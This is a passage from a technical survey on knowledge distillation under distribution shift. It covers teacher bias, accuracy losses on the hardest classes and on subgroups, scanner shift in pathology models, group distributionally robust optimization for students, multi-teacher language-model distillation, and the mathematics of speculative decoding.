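Hara and Hino then study small two-layer networks with random inputs, where the correct output depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that strengthening this factor does not change the student's training or its imitation error, but always raises the true error. The true error rises faster when the true function is more complex. In their calculations, larger students brought the imitation error down to about 0.09. But in the most complex case, with the strongest hidden factor, the gap between true error and imitation error was about 0.27, and enlarging the student barely changed it. An engineer who watched only the distillation loss would see steady progress and miss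 this gap.

The result follows almost directly from the setup, since the hidden factor never enters the teacher's outputs and the student trains only on those outputs. A student that also trained on labels might pick the factor up. The comparison helps distinguish a bad teacher from a student that is too small, as did the earlier split into the teacher's error and the rate of disagreement. The usual remedies for a biased teacher don't supply the information the teacher is missing. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) lists temperature scaling, filtering by confidence, added noise and combining several teachers, and points out that all of them still train the student to imitate.

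Drift can create the same situation, although the inputs in this model don't drift. A loan model trained only on years of steady interest rates had no way to learn what a change in rates does, and neither did any copy of it. When rates rise, the model and its copies may all go wrong.

### Losing the hardest classes

A distilled student can also get better on average and worse at what it already found difficult. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, compared students with identical networks trained on labels alone. In many of their experiments the teacher was the same size as the student, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the harm. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

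| Data and networks | Average | Hardest classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 layers to 50 | +0.39 | −0.43 (worst 10) |
| ImageNet, 34 layers to 34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (worst 10) |
| ImageNet, 34 layers to 18 | +0.15 | −3.60 (worst 10) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes of small images | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst 1) |
| CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst 1) |
| CIFAR-10 with some classes made rare | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst 1) |

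On an easy dataset with enough examples of every class, distillation helped the hardest class more than it helped classes on average. Making classes rare reversed this for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10, where a few examples were apparently enough to learn from. So rare classes signal a risk of this reversal but don't guarantee it.

Distillation can also reduce accuracy for some groups of people. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a model that predicts from census-type data whether someone earns at least $50,000. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and by 2.4 points for Black women.

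They trace the harm to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong. For each test image, they computed a margin, which is the teacher's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. They sorted the classes in the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes into ten bins by the teacher's accuracy. The average margin was negative in five bins, and in those bins the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

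Their remedy gives each class y its own weight for the teacher's part of the loss:

α_y = max(0, average of [p_y − mean of the other classes' probabilities])

The average is over held-out labeled examples of class y, and p_y is the teacher's probability for y. If the teacher does badly on a class, the student learns that class from the labels. On the same data, this raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%, above the 2.3% for a student trained on labels alone. On ImageNet it recovered most of the loss on the ten worst classes. The method needs labeled examples of classes that have few, and it still minimizes an average, unlike the methods that target the worst group directly.

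All of these tests use matched data, without drift. Subgroup shift makes the losses serious. In one experiment on CIFAR-100 with rare classes, distillation gained about 1 point overall but lost about 2 points on the ten rarest classes, which make up a tenth of the test set. If accuracy within each class stayed the same, the distilled student would become less accurate overall than the undistilled one once those ten classes made up more than about 40% of the inputs in deployment.

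### A cutoff that fails on a new scanner

Pathologists count dividing cells, or mitotic figures, to judge how fast a tumor is growing. Large models trained on huge collections of tissue images can distinguish mitotic figures from look-alikes, but they are slow, and a single slide holds thousands of candidates. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, distilled four such models and tested the students on images from a scanner not used in training.

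The study used 150 breast cancer cases, 50 from each of three scanners, with 1,721 mitotic figures and 2,714 look-alikes. Training used images from two scanners and testing used the third, with each scanner held out in turn. The students were a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and a ConvNeXt-T, a newer design with 28 million. The teachers had 310 million to 1.15 billion. One control was a student trained on expert labels without a teacher.

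Gao and colleagues measured two things. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mitotic figure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen look-alike, so it depends only on ranking. F1 depends on the yes-or-no answers. With TP for mitotic figures found, FP for false alarms and FN for mitotic figures missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The distinction matters because a scanner can shift every score in the same direction. Suppose two mitotic figures score 2.0 and 0.8, two look-alikes score −0.5 and −1.7, and the cutoff is 0. If a new scanner lowers all four scores by 1, the ranking is still perfect, but the second mitotic figure now scores −0.2, so the model misses it.

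Something like this happened to the distilled ResNet-18, which labeled 21% of cells mitotic on one scanner when the true share was 35%. Even if all those labels had been right, it would have missed two in five mitotic figures, and its F1 couldn't have exceeded 0.75. On another scanner it labeled 58% mitotic when the true share was 38%. The errors went in opposite directions, so no correction chosen in advance would have fixed both.

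None of the four teachers gave the ResNet-18 student a clear gain in F1 over training without a teacher, but its AUROC rose from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. Gao and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers ranking but not robustness, which slightly overstates how well ranking transferred. The teachers' AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.929, and even the best ResNet-18 closed less than half the gap to the best teacher. ConvNeXt-T did better, recovering between 36% and 63% of its teacher's lead in F1.

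### What the repairs cost

Gao and colleagues divide the student's loss into three layers and repair the cheapest first.

The operating point is where the cutoff falls relative to the scores. To correct it, they run the teacher on a few unlabeled images from the new scanner and add one number, b, to all the student's logits, chosen to minimize the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best b makes the student's average probability of "mitotic" equal the teacher's. Adding b therefore matches the student's estimate of how common mitotic figures are to the teacher's, without changing the student's ranking.

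Only the ResNet-18 has normalization statistics, the averages and variances it recorded during training and uses to rescale its internal signals. A new scanner makes them out of date, but recomputing them requires only unlabeled images.

The representation is everything else the network has learned. Changing it requires retraining the network on unlabeled images from the new scanner, using the teacher's outputs as targets.

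To keep the test fair, the researchers fitted each repair on half of the new scanner's images and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. These are the F1 scores on the new scanner with H-optimus-0, the largest teacher:

| | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T | Needed from the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, no teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 | Nothing |
| Distilled | 0.725 | 0.765 | Nothing |
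| Operating point repaired | 0.762 | 0.801 | About 5 unlabeled images and the teacher |
| Statistics recomputed as well | 0.777 | – | Unlabeled images and the teacher |
| Distilled student retrained | 0.788 | 0.805 | 25 unlabeled images, the teacher and retraining |
| Retrained without any large model | 0.769 | 0.775 | 25 unlabeled images and retraining |
| Teacher | 0.814 | 0.814 | Nothing |

Repairing the operating point worked as well as choosing a cutoff with the new scanner's labels. With a single image, the repair gave the ResNet-18 an F1 of 0.740, compared with 0.646 for a cutoff chosen from that image's labels. For three of the four teachers, the two repairs that need no retraining accounted for 51% to 75% of the teacher's lead over the ResNet-18 trained without a teacher.

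In the control row without a large model, an ensemble of small students, themselves trained without a teacher, labeled the new images. Those images alone brought most of the benefit of retraining, 75% to 96% for the ResNet-18, depending on the teacher, and 57% for ConvNeXt-T. The large teacher clearly improved only ConvNeXt-T, by 0.030.

The teacher is harder to replace at the operating point. A simpler repair is to move the cutoff until the student classifies the same share of cells as mitotic as it did on the old scanners. For the ResNet-18, this worked as well as the teacher-based repair (0.760) while mitotic figures were about as common as before. But when Gao and colleagues removed enough mitotic figures to lower their share to 20%, the simpler repair scored 0.566, worse than leaving the cutoff alone (0.609) and well below the teacher-based repair (0.646).

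That repair also copies the teacher's mistakes. One teacher, UNI, had an unusually low cutoff and classified too many cells as mitotic on new scanners. Matching it improved the ResNet-18 by only 0.004.

After retraining, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.009 below the teacher H-optimus-0 and about the same as another teacher, Virchow2. It classified 7,899 cells per second, compared with 80 for H-optimus-0 and 128 for Virchow2. Retraining also took little compute, as the study trained nearly all of its 936 networks in about 22 hours on one graphics card. A hospital would still have to notice that its model needs retraining, collect the images and have the large teacher available.

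The study covers one organ and three scanners. It doesn't report F1 on the training scanners, so the students may have trailed their teachers there too. But the share of positive calls was wrong on the new scanners, which is direct evidence that the cutoff failed there, and better cutoffs recovered much of the loss without changing how the student ranked inputs.

### A student more robust than its teacher

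In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same teacher. The researchers, from the companies Owkin and Bioptimus, distilled H-optimus-0 into H0-mini, which has 86 million parameters, and found the student more robust to scanner changes.

H0-mini is a general encoder that turns a small image of tissue into an embedding, a list of numbers for other models to use. Filiot and colleagues scanned slides in 13 stainings on each of seven scanners and compared the embeddings of the same piece of tissue from different scans. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and how often the matching piece ranked among the ten closest of all the pieces on both slides.

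| | H0-mini | H-optimus-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, different scanner | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Match in top ten, different scanner | 86% | 74% |
| Match in top ten, different staining | 32% | 33% |
| Match in top ten, both different | 18% | 17% |

The student has a clear advantage across scanners, but on the retrieval measure that advantage disappears across stainings. High similarity alone does not ensure good retrieval. PLIP, an older model, also had a similarity score of 0.92 across scanners but found the match only 5% of the time.

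The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Embeddings can stay close together while a small, consistent shift moves every score toward one side of a cutoff. Gao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify an image's scanner almost perfectly from the internal features of any of their teachers or of the distilled ResNet-18 they tested, and with 96% accuracy from those of the student trained without a teacher. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* that large pathology models pick up traces of scanners and laboratory procedures. A model can evidently encode this information and still rank cells well.

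Besides comparing embeddings, Filiot and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each encoder to predict breast cancer markers, then compared predictions for the same tumor across scanners and stainings. H0-mini's predictions agreed at least as well as its teacher's in every comparison. For inherited BRCA mutations in one group of patients, agreement was 0.92 for H0-mini and 0.42 for its teacher, on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. This measure penalizes a shift between two scans, so it is closer to clinical use. But it compares new scans only with each other, and the predictions for both could be off by the same amount from those for the slides used to set a cutoff. The study's accuracy measure for these predictions was also AUROC, which ignores the cutoff.

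The students were also trained on very different data. H0-mini learned from 43 million pieces of tissue covering 16 cancer sites, while Gao and colleagues' students learned a single task from at most 3,260 cells imaged on two scanners. H0-mini's results are good evidence for using broad transfer data, at least where the output is an embedding. It is still unclear whether its advantage extends to a yes-or-no diagnosis, because Filiot and colleagues didn't fix a cutoff on one set of scanners and apply it to another.

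## The view that training must target the worst case

Almost all the students described so far learned by minimizing an average loss, in which a small group counts for little. The third view is that engineers should change that objective so that the group the student does worst on counts most, however small it is.

### From the average loss to the worst group

Suppose the transfer data contain three groups, and two possible students have these losses on them (invented numbers):

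| | Group 1 (60% of data) | Group 2 (35%) | Group 3 (5%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Student B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training leads to Student A, which has the lower average loss. But if the three groups are equally common in deployment, Student A's average loss rises to 0.67, while Student B's rises only to 0.43.

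Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a student with parameters θ, and p_g the group's share of the training data. Ordinary training solves

min over θ of Σ_g p_g · L_g(θ)

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the largest expected loss over a stated set of distributions. In group DRO, that set is every possible mixture of the known groups:

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

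The weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. For any student, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, so the inner maximum is that group's loss. Student B's loss can't exceed 0.5 on any mixture of these three groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which each group of patients has had a different combination of tests. The groups' proportions change whenever doctors change which tests they order.

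The standard algorithm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Training at each step only on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable, so they adjust the weights gradually:

new q_g = q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. After each update, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step on the reweighted loss, then repeats.

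Student A's losses on the three groups are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, the exponentials of the losses are 1.22, 1.35 and 4.48. Dividing each by their sum, 7.05, gives new weights of about 0.17, 0.19 and 0.64. Group 3 supplies only 5% of the data but now has 64% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.06, 0.08 and 0.86. As training reduces group 3's loss, its weight grows more slowly, and the weights stop changing once all three losses are equal. Real step sizes are much smaller, such as 0.1 or 0.01.

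Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra computation increased running time by less than 5%. They also proved that, for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but neural network losses aren't convex.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Group DRO on its own often does not help a large network. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize hair color, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

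| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, run to the end | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, run to the end | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

By the end of training, these networks classified almost every training example correctly, including the rare ones. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so giving a group more weight had almost no effect. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups, which the training loss didn't measure.

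Regularization, meaning anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, makes the weights matter again. Two forms are early stopping and a penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues had to raise from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds. When the network can't fit every example, group DRO determines which group it fits less well. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with group DRO and early stopping than with ordinary training run to the end.

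A simpler alternative is to give each group a fixed, equal weight. With every method tuned, this reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%). The tuning relied on labeled validation examples from every group, so an engineer who wants to reproduce these results needs such examples too.

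### Robust objectives for the teacher and the student

*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* applies group DRO to distillation, treating each class as a group. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained teachers and students with three objectives. The standard objective averages the loss over examples, the balanced one averages it over classes, and the robust one uses the loss on the worst class. They tried all nine pairings of teacher and student objectives.

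The transfer data may have no human labels, so the student's robust objective relies on the teacher to say which class an input belongs to. With p_y(x) as the teacher's probability for class y, s as the student and n inputs, it is

max over y of (1/π_y) · (1/n) Σ_i p_y(x_i) · ℓ(y, s(x_i)), where π_y = (1/n) Σ_i p_y(x_i)

If the teacher gives an image a 0.9 probability of "cat" and 0.1 of "dog", the image counts as 0.9 of a cat example and 0.1 of a dog example. Dividing by π_y, the total share of class y according to the teacher, keeps a class from counting less because it is rare.

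To deal with networks that fit all their data, the researchers moved the weights inside the loss. If the classes have weights c, the loss on an input of class y is

log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp( log(c_y / c_j) − (f_y − f_j) ) )

where f_y is the student's score for class y. With equal weights this is ordinary cross-entropy. If class y has four times the weight of class j, the student's score for y must lead by an extra log 4, or about 1.39, to get the same loss. So a student that already classifies every training example correctly still has to leave more room around the important classes.

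The need for this is less obvious with soft labels, which keep the loss above zero. The paper includes a proof that, with soft labels and a flexible enough student, plain weights and the margin version have the same best solution. But the teacher trained on the same images as the student, and a teacher often gives nearly all the probability to one class on its training images, so its soft labels may be almost hard.

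The algorithm also updates the class weights using losses on a separate validation set, where memorizing the training data can't mask poor generalization. Either people or the teacher can label that set. Using the teacher avoids the expense of human annotation, but its mistakes then affect which classes get more weight.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let R be a model's expected loss on its worst class, and let p\*_y(x) and π\*_y be the true class probabilities and true class shares. With teacher-labeled validation data, the paper's main theorem states that, with high probability,

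R(student) ≤ min over f of R(f)
+ 2Δ(n_val) + 2Δ(n)
+ 2B · max over y of E| p_y(x)/π_y − p\*_y(x)/π\*_y |
+ 4BZ · √(log m / K)

The first term is the lowest worst-class loss that any model of the student's type can reach. The other three lines limit how far the student's worst-class loss can exceed it.

The *estimation error* comes from measuring losses on n training examples and n_val validation examples instead of the whole distribution. It goes to zero as both samples grow.

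The *approximation error* measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, after each is divided by the class's share. More data won't reduce this error. B is the largest loss a single example can have.

The *convergence error* comes from stopping after K rounds of weight updates. Here m is the number of classes, and every class has a share of at least 1/Z. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this term. The bound is loose. With ten equally common classes, reducing it to a tenth of B takes about 370,000 rounds.

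The theorem assumes that the student could reproduce its teacher exactly, so it covers a student of the same size as the teacher but not the compressed students that most engineers want. It also assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class is the same in deployment as in training. Under those conditions the bound holds however the class proportions change, but it does not cover changes to the inputs within a class, such as a new drawing style or a new scanner.

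### What the experiments found

The clearest results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with teachers and students of the same size. The students used validation data labeled by their teachers.

| Teacher's objective | Student's objective | Worst class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No student | 86.48% | 93.74% |
| Robust | No student | 90.09% | 92.67% |
| Standard | Standard | 87.66% | 94.34% |
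| Standard | Robust | 90.94% | 92.54% |
| Robust | Standard | 90.12% | 94.07% |
| Robust | Robust | 85.14% | 89.58% |

Changing only the student's objective raised worst-class accuracy from 87.66% to 90.94% and lowered the average from 94.34% to 92.54%. Most of the worst-class gain doesn't depend on distillation, since the robust model trained without a teacher reached 90.09%.

The combination in the fifth row, a robust teacher with an ordinary student, seems to offer the best trade-off. It gained about 2.5 points on the worst class and lost only about 0.3 points on average.

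That combination also gave the best worst-class accuracy when the student was smaller, with 32 layers instead of 56. On CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation gave this student 41.8% accuracy on its worst class and 73.2% on average. A robust student objective lowered these to 38.9% and 62.3%. A robust teacher with an ordinary student gave 45.7% on the worst class and 71.4% on average.

On the worst 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an 18-layer student scored 20.6% after ordinary distillation, 22.4% with a robust objective and 23.9% with a robust teacher. Using the robust teacher lowered average accuracy by nearly 5 points. The undistilled 34-layer teacher scored 28.1% on these classes. Students with 34 layers scored at most 26.6%, so none of these methods fully recovered the accuracy lost in distillation.

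Only the long-tailed datasets involved drift. The researchers thinned out the training classes until the most common had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, then tested on equal numbers of each, which is a subgroup shift. On CIFAR-10, the 32-layer student had 57.2% accuracy on its worst class after ordinary distillation. The best robust combination raised this to 74.5%, with an average of 78.0% across classes. But the balanced objective with an ordinary teacher achieved most of that gain (71.4%) and had a higher average of 81.1%. An engineer who expects the classes to be about equally common in use may not need a worst-case objective.

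### Why the most robust teacher can be the wrong one

A robust teacher and a robust student do worse together than either does with an ordinary model, which seems strange. The approximation error may explain why. It measures only whether the teacher's probabilities rise and fall in the right proportions within each class, so it doesn't directly reflect the teacher's worst-class accuracy.

Suppose foxes make up 2% of images and the true probability that a particular image shows a fox is 0.2, or 10 times the overall rate. If the teacher gives that image 0.1 and gives foxes 1% overall, its ratio is also 10. A teacher that halves the fox probability for every image would rarely answer "fox" and would have poor worst-class accuracy, yet its error for that class would be zero because the ratios match. The student could restore the missing factor of two by itself.

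A robust teacher's probabilities are already reweighted by class. The paper shows that the best robust model multiplies each true probability by a factor for its class and then rescales. If an image is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, a robust teacher that doubles the weight of dogs gives 0.43 for "cat" and 0.57 for "dog". Those probabilities may be right for the worst class, but they misstate how likely each animal is. A robust student that learned from them and doubled the weight of dogs again would end up at 0.27 and 0.73.

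The validation labels offer some evidence for this explanation. When people instead of the teacher labeled the validation set, the doubly robust student improved from 85.1% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.6% to 42.7% on CIFAR-100. So part of the damage came from using a skewed teacher's labels to identify which classes were doing badly.

With an ordinary teacher and plenty of examples per class, the teacher's validation labels did slightly better than human ones (90.9% against 89.4% on CIFAR-10). On the long-tailed version, where an ordinary teacher does poorly on the rare classes, its labels did much worse than human ones (63.9% against 73.6%). Human validation labels seem worth collecting when some classes are rare.

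An ordinary student applies no correction of its own, so it can inherit the teacher's correction. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for students with several teachers. Distilling from ordinary ensembles lowered worst-group performance by up to 10%. When the researchers first retrained each teacher's last layer on group-balanced data, the students did significantly better on their worst group, even though they were trained only on the teachers' outputs.

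### Groups defined by background or scanner

Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, extended the idea from classes to other groups. Their method, GroupDistil, computes the usual distillation loss separately for each group, updates the group weights with the exponential rule and trains on the weighted sum. On Waterbirds, they distilled a 50-layer teacher that had itself trained with group DRO into an 18-layer student:

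| | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (group DRO) | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| Small model, group DRO, no teacher | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 95.2% | 78.0% |
| Student, GroupDistil | 86.6% | 81.7% |

The student gained 3.7 points on its worst group but lost more than twice that, 8.6 points, on average. If extra examples from the worst group were added to the usual mixture of inputs, they would have to make up about 70% of the total before GroupDistil became more accurate overall. This assumes that both students have the same worst group. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation with the ordinary and robust students gives about 35%. An operator who needs every group to reach a minimum standard might still accept the lower average accuracy.

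Pairing a robust teacher with a robust student worked here, unlike in the CIFAR-10 case. But the average fell sharply, and Vilouras and colleagues didn't try an ordinary teacher, so the best pairing for this task is unclear.

They also tested GroupDistil on heart scans, where the task was to tell patients with a thickened heart muscle from healthy people. The training data included only two patients per class from the scanner used for testing. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.8% on one scanner and from 64.2% to 66.5% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The test sets contained six and 16 patients, respectively. In the smaller set, each patient supplies a sixth of the images, so the seven-point gain is equal to less than half of one patient's images. These tests are too small to support a conclusion about hospitals.

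GroupDistil also can't do much about a teacher that is wrong about the worst group, because human labels had only a tenth of the weight in its loss.

### When nobody knows the groups

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which Vilouras and colleagues call restrictive in practice. Class labels, or the teacher's guesses at them, are easy to get, but a speaker's accent or the make of a scanner may be missing from the records, and an engineer may not think of the group that matters.

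Group DRO can do harm when the groups are poorly chosen. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tests group DRO on the same data with different groupings. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy over the baseline, while others lowered it. Sagawa and colleagues, however, report that worst-group accuracy can stay high when the groups are somewhat wrong. Both findings can be true because a rough grouping, unlike an irrelevant one, may still separate the examples on which a shortcut fails.

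Some methods try to work without group labels. *RobustDebias* (2026) describes one that trains on the examples with the largest losses, and another that forms groups from a language model's internal representations. *ESLM* (2025) applies a similar idea to distilling language models, training the student to match the teacher only on the tokens the student scores as riskiest.

Without group labels, however, the algorithm can't easily separate a neglected group from bad data. An example may have a large loss because it belongs to a rare group or because its label is wrong. ColorMNIST, where a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, would be a hard case. *ESLM* also uses selection for a different purpose, to save computation and data, so a claim that it improves accuracy under drift would need separate evidence.

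### When a new kind of input arrives

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of groups that are already in the training data. Its guarantee does not cover a diversity shift, in which inputs come from a new group, such as cartoons when the training data contains only photographs and paintings. Group DRO might still help if a student that performs evenly across known groups also performs better on a new one.

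Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) tested this with image classifiers that learned from labels, without a teacher. They took seven datasets with several domains each, held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They gave each of nine algorithms the same amount of tuning and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains and group DRO 65.5%. Three quarters of the gap comes from DomainNet, where ordinary training scored 41.2% and group DRO 33.7%. On the other six datasets, the two were within two points. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using labeled images from the unseen domain, ordinary training averaged 68.9% and group DRO 68.4%.

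This is good evidence against using group DRO to prepare for unfamiliar kinds of image. It doesn't contradict the Waterbirds results, because the Waterbirds test set contains the same four groups as the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that every such algorithm relies on an assumption about what stays the same between domains, which nobody can test in advance.

A milder problem arises when a known group changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) simulates this for a model that predicts income by shifting people's education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with group DRO. Allowing for some uncertainty within each group as well as between groups raised it to 61%. So group DRO can help a good deal even when its assumptions hold only roughly.

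### How good the ordinary alternative is

Many of group DRO's large gains are over weak baselines. In the tests with early stopping, ordinary training had only 6.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, but 63.7% when Sagawa and colleagues tuned it over a wider range of settings. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) includes a similar comparison on nine datasets, without group labels. A stronger version of ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy on six of them, in one case from 41.7% to 75.6%, and changed it by about two points or less on the other three.

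Even so, tuning hasn't closed the gap on tasks with a strong shortcut. Group DRO still reached 91.4% on Waterbirds after the wider search. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which mostly uses training sets of only 800 examples, found that group DRO generally did better than retraining a network's last layer, though it took longer and usually gained less than two other correction methods. In one experiment, the network misclassified nearly all the minority-group examples beforehand and got about half right afterward, but accuracy fell in the majority groups. In another, the majority groups kept their high accuracy. The loss in average accuracy evidently depends on whether the network can classify both groups well at once, so engineers have to measure it for each task.

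### A language model with three teachers

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test on language models in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. They distilled three specialist teachers, for mathematics, code and following instructions, into one student with 3 billion parameters. The student wrote its own answers, and the relevant teacher scored them token by token. Each domain was a group, and its loss was the student's divergence from that domain's teacher.

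Plain group DRO had trouble identifying the worst domain because each loss came from a small batch of answers and was noisy. The domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 training steps. Excluding sudden spikes, the gap between the two highest losses was smaller than the noise more than half the time.

The exponential update makes this worse because errors in the measured losses stay in the weights. In the earlier example, suppose a group's true loss is 0.3 but one bad reading gives 1.5. That reading multiplies the group's weight relative to the others by an extra exp(1.2), or about 3.3, and that factor remains unless an opposite error cancels it. In the actual run, a burst of high code loss raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high to the end although code was no longer the worst domain.

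The losses also weren't comparable across domains, since some teachers are harder to match than others. With the raw divergence as the loss, the whole budget eventually went to code, even though instruction following was slipping furthest from its own best level.

Chen and colleagues therefore made three changes. They let the weights move far only when the difference between domains clearly exceeded the noise, clipped extreme readings to a range around the recent median, and defined the worst domain as the one that had slipped furthest from its own best level. The table compares the result with a fixed mixture, plain group DRO, and D³-MOPD, an earlier method that favors domains where the student is progressing fastest.

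| Score | Fixed mixture | Plain group DRO | D³-MOPD | Redesigned DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 23.9% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.4% | 23.4% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.3% | 22.1% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| IFBench (new kinds of instruction) | 21.0% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.1% |

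The redesigned method ranked first among all the methods tested on five of the six benchmarks, without sacrificing performance on any domain. That is better than the image results, where helping the worst group usually lowered average performance.

However, targeting the worst domain seems to explain only a small part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues stopped targeting it but kept the other two changes, the AIME 2024 score fell from 26.7% to 26.2%, and the IFEval score rose from 74.7% to 75.7%. Removing the allowance for noise lowered the AIME 2024 score to 25.5%. These were single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from a steadier schedule.

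IFBench, which tests 58 kinds of instruction that never appeared in the training prompts, is the exception among the six. The redesigned method did slightly worse there than plain group DRO, and Open-MOPD, which balances the domains without a worst-case objective, scored highest, at 23.7%.

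## The view that a student must be checked and updated in use

Group DRO protects a student against new mixtures of the groups listed before training. But nobody can list every accent, scanner or kind of request that will appear after release. People who hold the fourth view therefore want the operator to keep the teacher and compare the student with it on live inputs. This comparison needs no human labels.

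### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, the teacher checks every token the student proposes. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, designed the method to speed up large language models without changing their output. A large model normally runs once per token and spends most of each run reading its parameters from memory, so scoring five positions in one run takes about as long as generating one token. A small student, known as the draft model, therefore writes a few tokens, and the teacher then computes its own probabilities at all those positions in a single run.

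Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the teacher's. The system goes through the draft in order and keeps each token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token from the teacher, whose probabilities for the next position are already available. When the teacher always picks its most likely token, the system keeps a drafted token only if it matches the teacher's choice, as *TVP* (2026) describes.

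Suppose only three tokens could come next (invented numbers):

| | "the" | "a" | "its" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Teacher, p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Enters as an accepted draft | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Enters as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Final probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "the" too often, so the system keeps it only three quarters of the time (0.6/0.8). It always keeps the other two tokens. The overall chance of rejection is 0.2, and after a rejection it always substitutes "a", the only token to which the draft model gives too little probability. The final probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

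The same thing happens with any probabilities. Token x enters the text as an accepted draft with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is Σ max(0, p − q). The replacement rule divides by this sum, so x enters as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The two probabilities add to p(x). *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) contains a parallel proof.

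Adding up the accepted drafts over all tokens gives the chance that the system accepts a proposal:

Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q| = 1 − TV(p, q)

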